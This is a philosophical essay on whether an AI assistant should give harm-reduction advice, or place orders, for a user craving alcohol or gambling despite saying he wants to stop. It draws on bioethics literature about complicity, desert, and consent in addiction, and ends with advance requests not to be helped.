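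A utilitarian could reply that leaving out harms is a mistake in the calculation, and that the remedy is to include them. But someone must first decide what counts as a harm. The invented figures used earlier for the drinker covered his injuries tonight and the damage from another year of drinking. They left out his family's worry and any pleasure he gets from the evening. (King mentions critics who say that the benefits of drug use are rarely counted either.) Pauly (2008), in *Harm reduction through a social justice lens*, objects that a service focused on the harms of drugs may ignore the homelessness, violence and poverty around them.

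The principle of giving priority to the worst off applies less well to an AI assistant than to a needle exchange. Many people who come to an exchange are poor or ill, but an assistant may get the same question from a banker and from someone living in his car, and often can't tell them apart. Still, one more answer costs very little, so it doesn't compete with leukemia treatment for money, and the people who gain most from it are probably those who have nobody else to ask.

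### Whether harm reduction is morally neutral

People often define harm reduction as neutral about drugs and the people who use them. Fry, Treloar and Maher argue that researchers and practitioners have concentrated on evidence and technique and never agreed on a moral framework, and that this has harmed the field.

Kleinig considers several senses in which harm reduction could be "neutral." It isn't neutral in the sense of being only a technique, like hammering in a nail, because people who hand out needles believe that preventing HIV is good, and what counts as a harm is itself a moral question. His example is Snowflakes, an American program in which volunteers, usually conservative Christians, adopt and implant embryos left over from fertility treatment. Many of them object to the treatment but accept that it happens, and they try to prevent what they see as its worst result, the destruction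 of the embryos. By their own standards, they are practicing harm reduction, but someone who sees nothing wrong with destroying an embryo won't think they have reduced any harm.

Kleinig thinks people usually take harm reduction to involve no judgment about a behavior except that it is risky. Yet advocates take care to assure critics that needle programs don't increase drug use, and they generally concede that a large increase would be a serious objection even if total harm fell. That concession makes little sense unless they think drug use is bad for reasons other than infections and overdoses.

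Helen Keane, an Australian drug policy researcher, makes a more basic criticism. As King reports it, harm reduction may look value-free only because the countries that practice it already tend to judge policies by their consequences. Keane still sees a use for keeping moral values at the margins, which Kleinig quotes her as calling a "powerful rhetorical intervention" in a debate as moralized as the one about drugs. If a government wants to withhold care from people it disapproves of, a health worker who sets moral judgment aside can insist on the duty to provide it. Kleinig answers that this tactic has often failed in the United States, where advocates of needle exchange met moral objections with data and many of the proposed programs never opened.

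Keane's tactic seems to deserve more trust in a conversation than in a political campaign. The drinker has already made the case against drinking himself, and he may stop reading if the reply begins with a judgment. But the company has to decide whether its assistant should answer him or refuse, and it can't defend either choice without saying what it thinks matters. Kleinig prefers to say simply that harm reduction doesn't make help conditional on stopping, which is accurate and leaves the moral reasons open for discussion.

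### How a helper becomes complicit

Someone can believe that people who use drugs deserve respect and still not want to hand them a needle. Their worry is complicity, which means sharing moral responsibility for another person's wrong or harmful act. The objection has three premises: the act is wrong, the helper contributes to it, and contributing to a wrong act is itself wrong.

Most of the debate is about the second premise and relies on the philosopher Gregory Mellema's account of what a contribution is. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes enabling a harm, facilitating it and condoning it. Enabling means supplying a key ingredient without which the harm would not have happened as it did. Facilitating means making the harm more likely, and condoning means endorsing it, openly or by implication. Krieger illustrates all three with a murder in which one person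 sells the killer a gun, another tells him where to find the victim, and a third encourages him.

A gun seller can't excuse himself by saying that the killer could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. He supplied the weapon the killer used. One reviewer of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* finds this puzzling, because a replaceable seller clearly makes a difference in one sense but not in another. The same is true of someone who advises an assassin on where to stand, if the assassin would have found a good enough spot without the advice.

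Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino applied this account to needle exchanges and supervised consumption sites in *Complicity in Harm Reduction* (2020). As Krieger explains, they argued that these services don't condone drug use, because the people who run them can take a neutral view of it; don't facilitate it, because studies find no increase in drug use where they operate; and don't enable its harms, because people would inject anyway. They suggested that a clean needle is less like the murderer's gun than like a ballcap someone gives him.

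Krieger finds the comparison with a ballcap implausible. If someone overdoses using a needle from an exchange, the needle was a key ingredient in the overdose, and it doesn't matter that the person could have found another one, just as it didn't matter for the gun. Krieger also thinks such services generally facilitate harms, because supplying a key ingredient normally makes the particular harm more likely, even though total drug use may not rise. Safer supply is an even clearer case, since the doctor provides the drug itself.

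The two sides are partly talking about different harms. A sterile needle contributes nothing to an HIV infection and may well prevent one. But it does contribute to the injection, and therefore to an overdose if the heroin is too strong. Krieger therefore seems right that needle exchanges enable some harms. He is less convincing about facilitation. Someone who already has heroin and a used syringe will probably inject either way, and a clean syringe mostly changes his risk of infection. Population studies can't settle the question, because stable totals could hide a few people who otherwise would not have injected that night.

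### Whether the act is wrong, and whether that settles the matter

Krieger accepts that staff share some responsibility for an overdose at their site, but he thinks this makes them complicit in wrongdoing only if the drug use was wrong. He therefore thinks a defense against the charge of complicity has to show that the act they assist is not wrong, and he tries to show this for safer supply.

Krieger says that people with severe addictions take drugs to stay minimally well and functional, because stopping seems too painful or dangerous. He argues that this is not an immoral motive, whereas critics picture an addicted person selfishly pursuing pleasure at other people's expense. As for consequences, a prescription replaces street heroin of unknown strength with a known drug and removes much of the reason to steal. Krieger's argument concerns patients who have already tried the alternatives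 and failed, so even if abstinence would have better consequences, it may not be available to them.

Krieger also considers whether people have a duty not to harm themselves. Any such duty has to permit chemotherapy and organ donation, and he thinks a version that permits those will also permit safer supply, which aims at a benefit and accepts some harm as a side effect. A critic might say instead that the practice encourages the vice of self-indulgence. Krieger answers that patients with stable housing and work are better able to develop virtues than patients who spend the day looking for heroin.

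These arguments apply to fewer cases than they might seem to. Krieger defends prescribed drugs under medical supervision, and he says that needle exchanges and supervised sites, which facilitate illegal use, are harder to justify. The drinker's case is easier in one way, because alcohol is legal and he is the person most at risk. But he would clearly wrong other people if he drove home drunk, or if he were drunk while alone in charge of a small child. An assistant that tells him not to drive is trying to prevent that wrong, though it would be complicit if it told him how to avoid police checkpoints.

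The third premise deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Mellema holds that performing a contributing act is always blameworthy. The reviewer of his book complains that he assumes this, sets aside questions of justification, and says little about some of the most interesting cases, such as an undercover police officer who contributes to a crime to prevent something worse. If such contributions can be justified, harm reduction has a defense that doesn't depend on whether drug use is wrong. Even if injecting heroin is wrong and giving someone a needle contributes to it, preventing an HIV infection could be a good enough reason to provide the needle. Krieger is therefore too quick to conclude that if the drug use is immoral, the service apparently is too.

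In some of Krieger's examples, a doctor should give a sex worker antibiotics even though she will return sooner to work that endangers her health, and a patient who struggles to change her diet should still get statins for her cholesterol. Krieger treats medicine as special, and says that in everyday life we generally think it wrong to make other people's immoral or imprudent behavior easier. It isn't obvious which standard should apply to an AI assistant, which answers medical questions but has no professional license and has never examined the person asking.

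### Whether people deserve the consequences

Another objection to harm reduction is that people who use drugs deserve what happens to them. In *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, Porter (2020) suspects that much public opposition rests on this idea. She cites a study in which people who felt more moral outrage were more likely to prefer reducing drug use to reducing its harms. She grants, for the sake of argument, that justice means everyone getting what they deserve, and argues that justice still requires harm reduction.

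Porter's first reason is that many of the harms come from policy. British law made it an offense to supply someone with a needle for injecting illegal drugs, which made people more likely to share needles and catch HIV. She compares this to throwing rocks at cyclists and then saying they deserve their injuries because they knew cycling was dangerous. Her second reason is that even if taking a drug is wrong, it isn't as wrong as murder, and a lifelong infection or death is far too severe a penalty for drug use.

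Krieger rejects both arguments. He says that someone who thinks society should discourage drug use by making it riskier will also think that people who take the added risk deserve the result. He also distinguishes deserving a punishment from deserving an accident. Nobody should execute illegal drag racers, he says, but a racer's death in a crash is not disproportionate to what he did.

The drag racer example doesn't help the critic much, however. Even if his death would not be unfair, a paramedic who found him alive in the wreck would be wrong to leave him there, and an engineer who knew that his brakes were faulty should have told him. Objectors to harm reduction need to show that others may withhold help, which is a much stronger claim than that the person deserves the outcome. Porter also argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum of decent treatment, understood as basic kindness or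 as human rights, and that hardly any bad behavior forfeits it. Krieger's objections do little to weaken this argument.

Porter also denies that safety measures reward bad behavior. A seat belt lowers the risk of driving, but nobody thinks of it as a reward for driving, and a city can require seat belts while it campaigns for people to drive less.

Her argument about policy gives little reason to help the drinker. His whisky is unadulterated and its strength is on the label, so most of tonight's dangers come from the alcohol itself. The case for helping him has to rest on proportion and on the minimum that everyone is owed, which seem sufficient. He may deserve a hangover, but it is hard to believe that he deserves to stop breathing because nobody warned him about mixing alcohol with sleeping pills.

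The bioethicist Travis Rieder raises a different doubt about desert in Cato Unbound's *There’s a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019). He describes addiction as an injury to the will. If people can't fully control what they do, we can't hold them fully responsible for it, just as we don't with children or people under coercion. This weakens the comparison with the drag racer, who presumably chose to race. It also weakens defenses of harm reduction that appeal to the user's autonomy, since the choices of someone with an injured will may not reflect what he wants. For this reason, Krieger asks for safeguards when patients consent to safer supply.

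### An assistant that only answers questions

An assistant may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. If it isn't, the complicity belongs to the company that trained it and decided how it should respond, but the same three tests apply.

Telling a drinker that alcohol is dangerous in combination with sleeping pills does little to enable harm. The drinker doesn't need this fact to drink or to be harmed by drinking, and not knowing it comes closer to contributing to the harm. The warning is therefore even less like the murderer's gun than the ballcap is.

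Someone who wants a stronger effect could also read a list of dangerous drug combinations as a list of suggestions. An assistant that supplied the list for that purpose would be more like a person who tells an assassin where to stand. Many facts about drug interactions can be used in both ways, so an assistant has to consider what the user has asked for, what he has said about his plans, and how its answer is put together. It can say which combinations to avoid and what the warning signs are without explaining how to intensify anything. If a fact really is key to causing harm, the assistant isn't excused because the user could have found it on the internet, just as a gun seller isn't excused because the buyer could have gone to another shop.

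Advice can facilitate drinking without facilitating harm. In the invented example used earlier, advice that made drinking much safer also made the man more likely to drink, but it lowered the expected harm. That should satisfy someone who objects to drinking only because it is dangerous, but not someone who thinks that getting drunk is wrong in itself or that the man wrongs himself by breaking his resolution.

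The company also differs from a nurse, who decides whether to help one person she can see. It is in effect choosing a policy for everyone who sends a similar message, including some people who were only half considering a drink. Krieger had reason to say that population figures can't show whether a particular needle made a particular overdose more likely. But the company's decision affects a population, so the relevant evidence is population figures, which nobody has collected.

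Whether an assistant condones drinking depends mostly on how it words its answer. As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush said that needle exchanges signal "nothing but abdication," and Kleinig quotes him as wanting children to hear a clear message about right and wrong choices. A calm reply to the drinker's question doesn't seem to send the message that Bush feared. People don't assume that a pharmacist who explains how a drug interacts with alcohol approves of the customer's drinking. However, an assistant could easily condone the drinking by accident if it used the cheerful tone it uses to help plan a party and told him that he had earned a night off. He has said that he wants to stop, so not mentioning this at all could also look like agreement that the resolution didn't matter. One sentence acknowledging it would be enough, and he could ignore it.

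### An assistant that also acts

Some assistants can now fill in forms and buy things for their users. Suppose the man asks the assistant to order a bottle of whisky, or someone trying to give up gambling asks it to place a bet on tonight's game.

Here the assistant does supply a key ingredient, because it ordered the whisky that the drinker drinks and staked the money that the gambler loses. Either of them could have done the same on his phone in a minute or two, but on Mellema's account this doesn't excuse the assistant.

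Acting is also more likely to facilitate the behavior. Finding a card, typing in an address or walking to the store takes time, and a craving may weaken before the user has finished. Krieger mentions that people with addictions discount later rewards unusually steeply when they could use a drug now, which suggests that even small delays could matter. An assistant that completes the purchase on request removes the delay, while one that gives a warning about sleeping pills leaves all of those steps to the user. Acting makes less difference to whether the assistant condones the behavior, since it can place an order without expressing any opinion of it.

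Safer supply, in which doctors provide the drug itself, is not a precedent for an assistant that orders whisky or places bets. Krieger defends it only for patients with a formal diagnosis, after a careful weighing of risks, when other treatments have failed, and with continuing supervision. More fundamentally, the prescribed drug replaces something more dangerous. Whisky that an assistant orders is as strong as whisky the man buys himself, and a bet is no safer because software placed it, so the assistant would contribute to the act without reducing any harm.

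If he wants it to, an assistant could still act for him by booking a taxi, ordering dinner, or messaging a friend to ask her to come over. These actions contribute to his safety as the advice does, probably more reliably, because he doesn't have to remember them when he is drunk.

The hardest case is one in which supplying alcohol would prevent something worse. Suppose a user is already drunk, has run out, and says he will drive to the store unless the assistant orders more. A delivery could save someone's life, but the assistant should first try to get him to stay home without it, by offering food or suggesting that he give his keys to a neighbor. If that fails, a consequentialist might well place the order, and so might anyone who thinks contributing to a lesser wrong can be justified. But the assistant cannot check whether he has a car, and if it always gives in to this threat, people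 will learn to make it. A company could reasonably decide that its assistant should never order the alcohol, while admitting that this will sometimes be the wrong decision.

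## Whether safer-use help respects someone who disowns the craving

The man who plans to drink tonight told the assistant a few days ago that he wanted to stop. If it helps him plan the evening, he might feel the next morning that it acted on his craving and ignored what he had said he wanted. He could make that complaint whether or not the assistant was complicit in his drinking.

### The charge of siding with the craving

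As an argument, the complaint has three premises:

1. Someone who disowns a craving does not endorse acting on it.
2. Helping him do what he does not endorse sides with the desire against the person.
3. Siding with a desire against the person who has it wrongs him.

If all three are true, risk-reducing help wrongs him even when it keeps him safe.

The first premise fits a common philosophical account of temptation. Edmund Henden's *Addiction and autonomy* (2023) quotes Orlandi and Stroud, who hold that a tempted person's choices are "influenced by a factor whose influence she rejects." Henden also distinguishes two ways people can take a drug without truly wanting to. In Frankfurt's version, the man still wants not to drink as he pours the whisky. In the other version, which the most influential recent theories share, he changes his mind between breakfast and six, and changes it back the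 next day.

A common explanation for such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward climbs steeply as it gets close. A simple version of the formula divides the size of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a drink is worth 50 and staying sober is worth 80, but the benefits of staying sober arrive a day after the drink. Six days before the drink, it is worth 50/7, or about 7, and staying sober is worth 80/8, or 10. When the drink is in front of him, it is worth 50, and staying sober is worth only 40. If he discounted by the same percentage every day, his preference would not flip just because the drink had come closer.

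In Frankfurt's version, the user rejects his own request even as he types it. In the other version he means what he asks, so the objector has to explain why the opinion he held that morning should count for more. The philosopher Neil Levy's explanation, as Henden summarizes it, is that a person's long-standing preferences unify his life over time, and he can't put them into effect if his judgment shifts whenever a drink is near.

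Two other philosophers, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu, doubt the first premise. They argue that drug use is so stigmatized that we should be skeptical when people say they use drugs against their will. The drinker's first message may have been something he felt he ought to say. An assistant can't rule this out, but it would need some evidence before treating his stated wish as insincere.

### "If I use, let me survive it"

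The main reply is to accept the first premise and reject the second. At breakfast, the man would rank a sober evening first, an evening of drinking with precautions second, and an evening of drinking without them last. He wants not to drink, but he also wants to take precautions if he does. Someone who uses heroin might similarly want to survive if they use.

By six, the sober evening has dropped to the bottom of his ranking, but he still has no reason to prefer driving home drunk to taking a taxi. He ranks drinking with precautions above drinking without them both at breakfast and at six, so advising him only on precautions doesn't mean siding with his craving against him. Some of the advice even brings the evening closer to what he wanted at breakfast. Eating first, for example, delays the first drink. He may find that annoying at six but be glad of it later.

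The conditional wish also limits what the assistant should say. The assistant should tell the man the signs of alcohol poisoning but not which drink will get him drunk fastest, because the second answer doesn't serve his wish to stop.

Krieger gives an example that supports this reply, although he uses it for another purpose. Xylazine is an animal sedative that causes severe wounds in people who inject it. Someone may keep injecting it while desperately wishing it didn't wound him, and he will seek medical care to avoid losing a limb. Krieger concludes that people with addictions still value life, health, companionship and freedom from pain. If so, the conditional wish is usually a safe guess even when nobody has stated it.

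It isn't always safe to assume that someone who disowns a craving wants help getting through a lapse safely. Someone who writes that he doesn't care whether he wakes up tomorrow has not expressed that wish, and he needs help with that feeling before he needs advice about drinking. Other people want drinking to stay unpleasant. Disulfiram, a medication for alcohol dependence, makes people ill if they drink, so someone who takes it has chosen to make a lapse worse, though he presumably still wants to survive one. A user might also have asked the assistant beforehand to refuse him safer-use help, which is a harder case because he has told it what he wants it to do.

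### Willing, unwilling and undecided users

The argument about siding with the craving doesn't apply to Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad of his craving and endorses acting on it. Henden thinks many people with severe addictions are like this, at least for a time. He cites a US government estimate that 21.1 million people needed treatment in 2006 and weren't getting it, and that only 4.5% of them felt they needed it. That figure excludes people in treatment, who were probably more likely to want to stop.

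Henden also denies that the willing user is fully autonomous. He argues that people with severe addictions often have trouble regulating their emotions and come to rely on the drug to do it. Over time, feelings about the drug crowd out other concerns, until using it becomes central to their idea of a good life. They can still make choices and do what they want, but they have partly lost the ability to want a different life.

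Henden's example is "John," an alcoholic he interviewed. When John first left rehab, at 50, his employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he didn't sober up, and his doctor had told him that he would probably die. He knew all this, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry." He bought a liter of vodka and went back to drinking with relief. A few months later, after losing his job and, temporarily, the use of his legs, he tried abstinence. By the time of the interview, he had been sober for eleven years and thought life was much better without alcohol.

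If Henden is right, an assistant couldn't justify helping John just by saying he wanted to drink. But the conditional wish would still justify keeping him alive. John had to survive his last months of drinking to change his mind, though we can't tell from a survivor's story how often people change theirs.

The objection to safer-use help is meant for the user who wishes he didn't crave alcohol, but such help respects him if he is going to drink anyway. He may still wish the assistant had tried harder to talk him out of it. That complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't justify refusing him, because an assistant can offer to help him stay sober and also warn him not to mix alcohol with sleeping pills.

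Many people are neither clearly willing nor clearly unwilling. Koepke (2022), in *Responsibility and Addiction*, describes some who hate their addiction and struggle against it daily, others who have given up in shame after repeated failures, and others who find meaning in being an "addict." She thinks many fall somewhere in between and find it hard to keep a consistent view. With these users, offering safer-use help could determine whether they drink.

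The earlier calculations counted only harm, but even a perfectly safe evening of drinking may disappoint the man. Suppose he rates a sober evening at 100, drinking without precautions at 0, and drinking with them at 40. If he gets no advice and is 50% likely to drink, the evening's expected value is 50. If advice makes him take precautions but raises the chance of drinking to 75%, the expected value is 25 + 0.75 × 40 = 55, so the advice still helps him. If it raises the chance to 90%, the expected value is 10 + 0.90 × 40 = 46, and he would have been better off without it.

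When advice tips someone into giving in to a craving, the charge that the assistant sided with the craving is partly true, even if the assistant meant to do something else. Whether the advice was still right depends on the size of the effect.

An offer of help could lead someone to drink by making drinking feel safer or by implying that he is bound to fail at abstaining. Henden (2013), in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, points out that it isn't rational to intend something you believe you won't do. People who are convinced they can't do it therefore find it hard to form the intention to abstain, although they may be able to carry it out. A reply that begins "since you're going to drink anyway" could strengthen that conviction in someone who hasn't decided whether to drink.

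The length of the reply may matter too, because a page about how to drink may keep an undecided person thinking about drinking for the next few minutes. Henden (2016), in *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent*, cites evidence that users of alcohol, heroin, tobacco and other drugs pay selective attention to anything associated with the drug, which can make them lose sight of longer-range goals.

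An assistant should treat a request for safety advice differently from an admission of craving. If a user writes only that he can't stop thinking about a drink, it makes sense for the assistant to ask what he wants to do and help him get through the next hour, and to warn him only if he faces a particular danger.

### Whether someone addicted to heroin can consent to heroin

All this assumes that the assistant can learn what the man wants from messages he writes while craving a drink. Bioethicists have debated a similar problem in supervised heroin treatment. Researchers who give people heroin need their consent, and consent counts only if the person has decision-making capacity. According to Henden, the usual test is whether someone can understand the information, appreciate what it means for him, compare the options rationally, and communicate a choice. Many ethicists also require reasonably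 stable values.

Louis Charland argued in "Cynthia's Dilemma" (2002) that researchers should presume that people addicted to heroin lack this capacity unless shown otherwise. According to *Problems of Control*, an article on mental capacity law, he reasoned that compulsion is inherent to dependence and interferes with weighing risks and benefits, so that people's decisions about heroin are "warped" and its benefits "overweighted." Charland also compared addiction to severe depression. A deeply depressed patient may underestimate a treatment's risks because his values have changed, and an addicted one may overestimate the drug's value. Unlike depressed patients, addicted people keep reversing their preferences as they crave, use and withdraw, so they lack stable values from which to decide.

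Charland had in mind the 27 people who received heroin in a trial in Geneva. Of these, 22 had severe depression, 25 had severe anxiety, and 18 had attempted suicide at least once. He did not conclude that the trials should stop. He thought that if the risks were low and the benefits high, researchers could ask someone else to consent on the patient's behalf or apply a lower standard of capacity.

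*Problems of Control* draws a parallel with English court cases about patients who refused treatment for anorexia. If a patient's refusal is in doubt because his illness distorts his thinking about food, then by the same reasoning a dependent drinker's decisions about alcohol treatment are in doubt too. Charland's argument therefore applies well beyond heroin, and would cover the man in the example if he is dependent.

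Foddy and Savulescu (2006), in an article also called *Addiction and autonomy*, took the opposite view. They argued that people who approach researchers are likely to be sober, and that pressure makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible. They held that the craving for heroin can be resisted, since many people stop using it because of money, fear of arrest or their children. In their view, the craving is a strong but ordinary appetite, like hunger or sexual desire, and wanting something harmful is not evidence of irrational thought. They concluded that a sober person addicted to heroin must count as competent. Krieger notes that they also argued that offering people a place in a trial doesn't coerce them, because those who decline can go on as before.

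In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) applies the same idea to alcohol, gambling, sugar and the internet. People addicted to these may have poor self-control and act imprudently, but he regards both as features of the human condition, not diseases.

The fact that people quit is good evidence that cravings are not irresistible. The philosopher Hanna Pickard also denies that they are, and distinguishes cravings set off by a cue, cravings that serve a goal, and cravings that come from attachment to the drug. But a desire can distort a decision without being irresistible, and Krieger objects that addictive cravings differ from ordinary ones in intensity, duration and frequency. The two sides also have different people in mind. Foddy and Savulescu mention users who hold professional jobs and care for children, whereas heroin trials recruit people for whom other treatments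 have failed.

### Positions between the two

Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that the brain's dopamine system is central to addiction and that people can't directly control it. But they point out that people also have little control over their perceptual systems, yet can still control how they act on what they see.

Levy (2015), in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, thinks addiction impairs autonomy even if it is not a compulsion, so denying that it is one doesn't fully answer Charland. He defends the trials by arguing that people with addictions choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, and that research and treatment programs have none of the features of those circumstances. His theory of shifting judgment suggests that the main feature is an opportunity to use the drug soon. A man at home with a bottle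 in the kitchen has that opportunity, unlike someone discussing a treatment program at an appointment weeks before the first injection. Levy's reason for trusting consent in a clinic is therefore also a reason to distrust consent the man gives at home.

People can still make unsound decisions when the drug isn't at hand, however. In a handbook chapter, Levy observes that some people relapse by taking whatever is in front of them, while others spend hours or even days finding the money and then the drug. He thinks the best explanation for the second kind of relapse is that these people judge that they ought to use the drug. The drinker may therefore ask a careful question about risk even though his judgment has shifted.

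Henden agrees with Charland that researchers should not presume capacity, but for a different reason. His 2013 article defines a choice as voluntary unless the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Her belief counts even when it is wrong, so someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint acts non-voluntarily even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. Someone who literally can't refuse a prestigious, well-paid job may still accept it voluntarily if she takes it for the prestige and the money.

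The definition makes the strength of a craving less important than philosophers had assumed. Henden considers three ways an irresistible desire might undermine consent to a heroin trial. It could bypass choice, as a knee reflex does, but people who buy heroin plan around prices and police. It could remove the ability to say no, or it could work as a threat, through fear of withdrawal. But in both of those cases the person can still buy heroin on the street, and if she finds that acceptable, she joins the trial because she prefers it.

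The problem arises when street heroin is no longer acceptable to her. Henden argues that many long-term users reach a point where they can't bear the life any longer, but depression and failed attempts to quit have convinced them that they can't abstain. They consent to the trial because it looks like the only acceptable option. Paradoxically, the people most likely to be able to consent are those who still believe they could quit, and heroin trials aren't meant for them.

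Uusitalo and Broers objected that this standard is too demanding. On Henden's definition, they said, a woman with untreatable cancer could not voluntarily join a trial that might give her two more months. Henden replied that she could, if dying sooner was also acceptable to her and she preferred to live longer. If it was not acceptable, he would have to say that her consent was non-voluntary. That is hard to accept as a reason to turn her away, since many patients consent because the alternative is terrible.

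Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, ask which mistakes would do the most harm. If researchers assume that nobody addicted to heroin can consent, some people will stay on street heroin who would have been much safer in a trial, whereas if they assume that everybody can, some people who might have managed to abstain will settle into a prescription. Henden and Bærøe therefore recommend judging each person's circumstances and beliefs, though they admit that they have no empirical evidence about how people make these decisions. Racine and Rousseau-Lesage (2017), in *The Voluntary Nature of Decision Making in Addiction*, also reject an all-or-nothing answer, because a person's choices can become more or less voluntary as her cravings and her belief in her own freedom change.

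Steel and colleagues (2017) thought the debate had concentrated too much on the minds of trial participants. Many people can get supervised heroin treatment only by joining a study, a situation Steel and colleagues compared to medical research in poor countries, where the worry is exploitation. Charland (2017), in *Competence and Inequity Are Both Important to the Ethics of Supervised Injectable Opioid Assisted Treatment*, disagreed strongly with their conclusion but accepted that context and inequity matter.

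Some participants' experience supports Steel and colleagues. In NAOMI, the Canadian trial in which heroin kept more patients in treatment than methadone did, the prescriptions ended with the study. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* questions whether people consent without duress when a study is their only legal source of heroin. *Yet they failed to do so* quotes former participants who had signed the forms and knew it was a study. Staff told them it would not continue, but one man said the staff never quite extinguished "that little dream that we had." Another participant blamed the ethics approval, because the trial had no workable exit plan. They seem to have understood well enough what they were agreeing to, and to have had no other legal way to get heroin.

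### Krieger on choosing among forms of a drug

Krieger thinks Charland and his critics both get addiction wrong. Charland is wrong to say addicted people have no stable values, as the man with the xylazine wounds shows, and conflicting values don't stop anyone from comparing options. Foddy and Savulescu are wrong to treat cravings as ordinary appetites, because addicted people's control over their drug use is distinctively unreliable.

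Krieger himself proposes that addiction compromises a person's ability to choose between using and not using, but leaves mostly intact his ability to choose among comparable sources or forms of the drug. Suppose someone with a severe heroin addiction could have a small bag of strong heroin or a larger bag of weaker heroin, with the same total effect. His addiction wouldn't determine which he took. Nor would it make him prefer a doctor's heroin to a dealer's, so if he picks the doctor's, it's probably because he wants to be safe, as anyone would.

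This is useful for the conditional wish. The drinker's craving may well have caused his decision to drink, but he is asking how to drink with less risk, and on Krieger's view the choice of how to drink is still largely his own. An assistant can take the question seriously without assuming anything about whether he freely decided to drink.

The distinction has limits, though. Krieger relies mainly on thought experiments, and Charland complained that nobody had properly tested the capacity of the people heroin treatment is meant for. The two choices are also separate only if the person is going to use anyway. An undecided drinker who is offered a way to make the evening safer may choose to drink because the safer form is available, so the offer can affect the choice that addiction impairs.

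Krieger makes an exception for timing, since someone with an addiction may choose a little heroin now over far more tomorrow. A drinker is therefore least free to choose precautions that involve waiting, even if he sees the point of them. He may agree to leave his car keys with a neighbor but still start drinking before dinner.

### Consent in the middle of a craving

Krieger takes two conditions for valid consent from Foddy and Savulescu. The patient must be neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal, since either impairs his ability to reason about the treatment. Krieger adds that doctors should arrange the timing to minimize the role of steep discounting, which in practice means not offering the drug immediately. Henden's articles also assume that the person is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal.

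A man who writes to an assistant at six in the evening could fail all of these conditions. He may have already started drinking. If he drinks heavily every day and has had nothing since last night, he may be in withdrawal. The whisky is in the kitchen, so the reward is immediate. A clinic can deal with these problems by asking him to come back tomorrow, but that amounts to refusing him help with tonight's drinking.

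An assistant can't check any of the conditions either. It can notice slurred typing or a mention of shaking hands, but people can lack capacity without showing it. Bioethics Today's *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (2024) describes an argument by Marshall, Derse, Weiner and Joseph about patients just revived with naloxone. Some refuse further observation and seem to meet the standard tests of capacity, but their refusal may not be autonomous because of the combined effects of long-term opioid use, the overdose and the naloxone. A doctor at the bedside can misjudge such a refusal, so an assistant that sees only text can too.

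This would be a serious problem if giving someone safety advice required the same kind of consent as giving them heroin, but there are several reasons to think it doesn't.

Doctors need a patient's consent to do things that would otherwise wrong him, such as injecting him with a dangerous drug or enrolling him in an experiment. Telling him not to combine alcohol with sleeping pills wouldn't wrong him, so it doesn't require consent. Similarly, customers can read the warning on a bottle of pills without anyone first testing their capacity to consent.

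Withholding help also has a different result. A researcher who decides that someone can't consent to heroin can at least avoid giving him heroin, but an assistant that decides the drinker can't consent to advice withholds only the warning, and he still has the whisky. Henden and Bærøe worried that strict consent rules could leave some people worse off than they would be with no rule, and this seems even more likely when the help is only information.

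Even Charland was willing to lower the standard when the risks were small and the benefits large. A few sentences about driving and sleeping pills probably meet that condition for someone who has already decided to drink, although the benefit is unproven. If the man really can't make decisions for himself tonight, he needs protection more, and a warning is one of the mildest forms of protection.

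A critic could answer that information is not always mild, since it can tip an undecided person into drinking, and a list of dangerous combinations can suggest one to try. These objections concern the information's effects, and they would apply equally to a reader who was fully able to consent. They give the assistant reasons to choose its words carefully, whereas a lack of valid consent would be a reason to say nothing.

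Capacity matters more as advice becomes more like a prescription. Suppose the assistant worked out how much a user could drink, or adjusted its recommendations through the night as he told it how he felt. He would be relying on it much as a patient relies on a doctor, while his reports became less accurate and qualifications became harder for him to follow. It is safer to give advice that remains good if he understands only half of it, such as not driving, not adding other drugs, and calling an ambulance if someone can't be woken.

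A person may not take in even simple advice. John understood his doctor's warning well enough to repeat it, but he didn't appreciate it in the sense that the four-part test requires. However, his doctor was asking him to give up alcohol, and he thought that without it he would be "a sort of husk." A man who has already decided to drink can follow advice to leave the sleeping pills in the cabinet and still drink. That might make the advice easier to take in, though no one has tested this.

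Consent matters again when the assistant acts for him. If he agrees at six to let it book a taxi home, his impaired state matters little, because he would have agreed at breakfast too. If he asks it to order another bottle, he is choosing whether to drink when the reward is immediate. Foddy and Savulescu would accept that choice as his own if he was sober, but Krieger and Levy have good reasons to doubt it.

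## When the user has asked in advance not to be helped

A user who is trying to give up gambling tells an assistant, "If I ask you about betting, say no." A week later, on the night of a big game, he asks it which team to back. Unlike the drinker, who had said only what he wanted for himself, this user has told the assistant what to do. His earlier message is an advance request, an instruction given in a calm moment about how he wants others to treat him when a craving comes.

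### Why people bind themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to add more ropes if he begs them to let him go. The economist Thomas Schelling opened his essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) with this passage, and the social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after it.

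Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes why people might ask in advance not to be helped. A traveler knows he will want to watch the late movie but wants now not to watch it, so he asks for a hotel room without a television. He acts as if two selves took turns being in charge, each with strong opinions about what the other should do, though Schelling preferred not to say whether there really are two. The selves are never present together, so they can't easily bargain. The one in charge now can only limit the other's options, for instance by keeping no liquor in the house, leaving his money at home, or asking a friend for help.

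Asking a friend in advance not to help creates a problem, because the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. Suppose a man makes his friend promise to keep his car keys from him, then at midnight, drunk, tries to cancel the promise. Schelling thought that in familiar cases like this we side with the earlier self, because that self is the one "to whom we have to explain our own behavior tomorrow."

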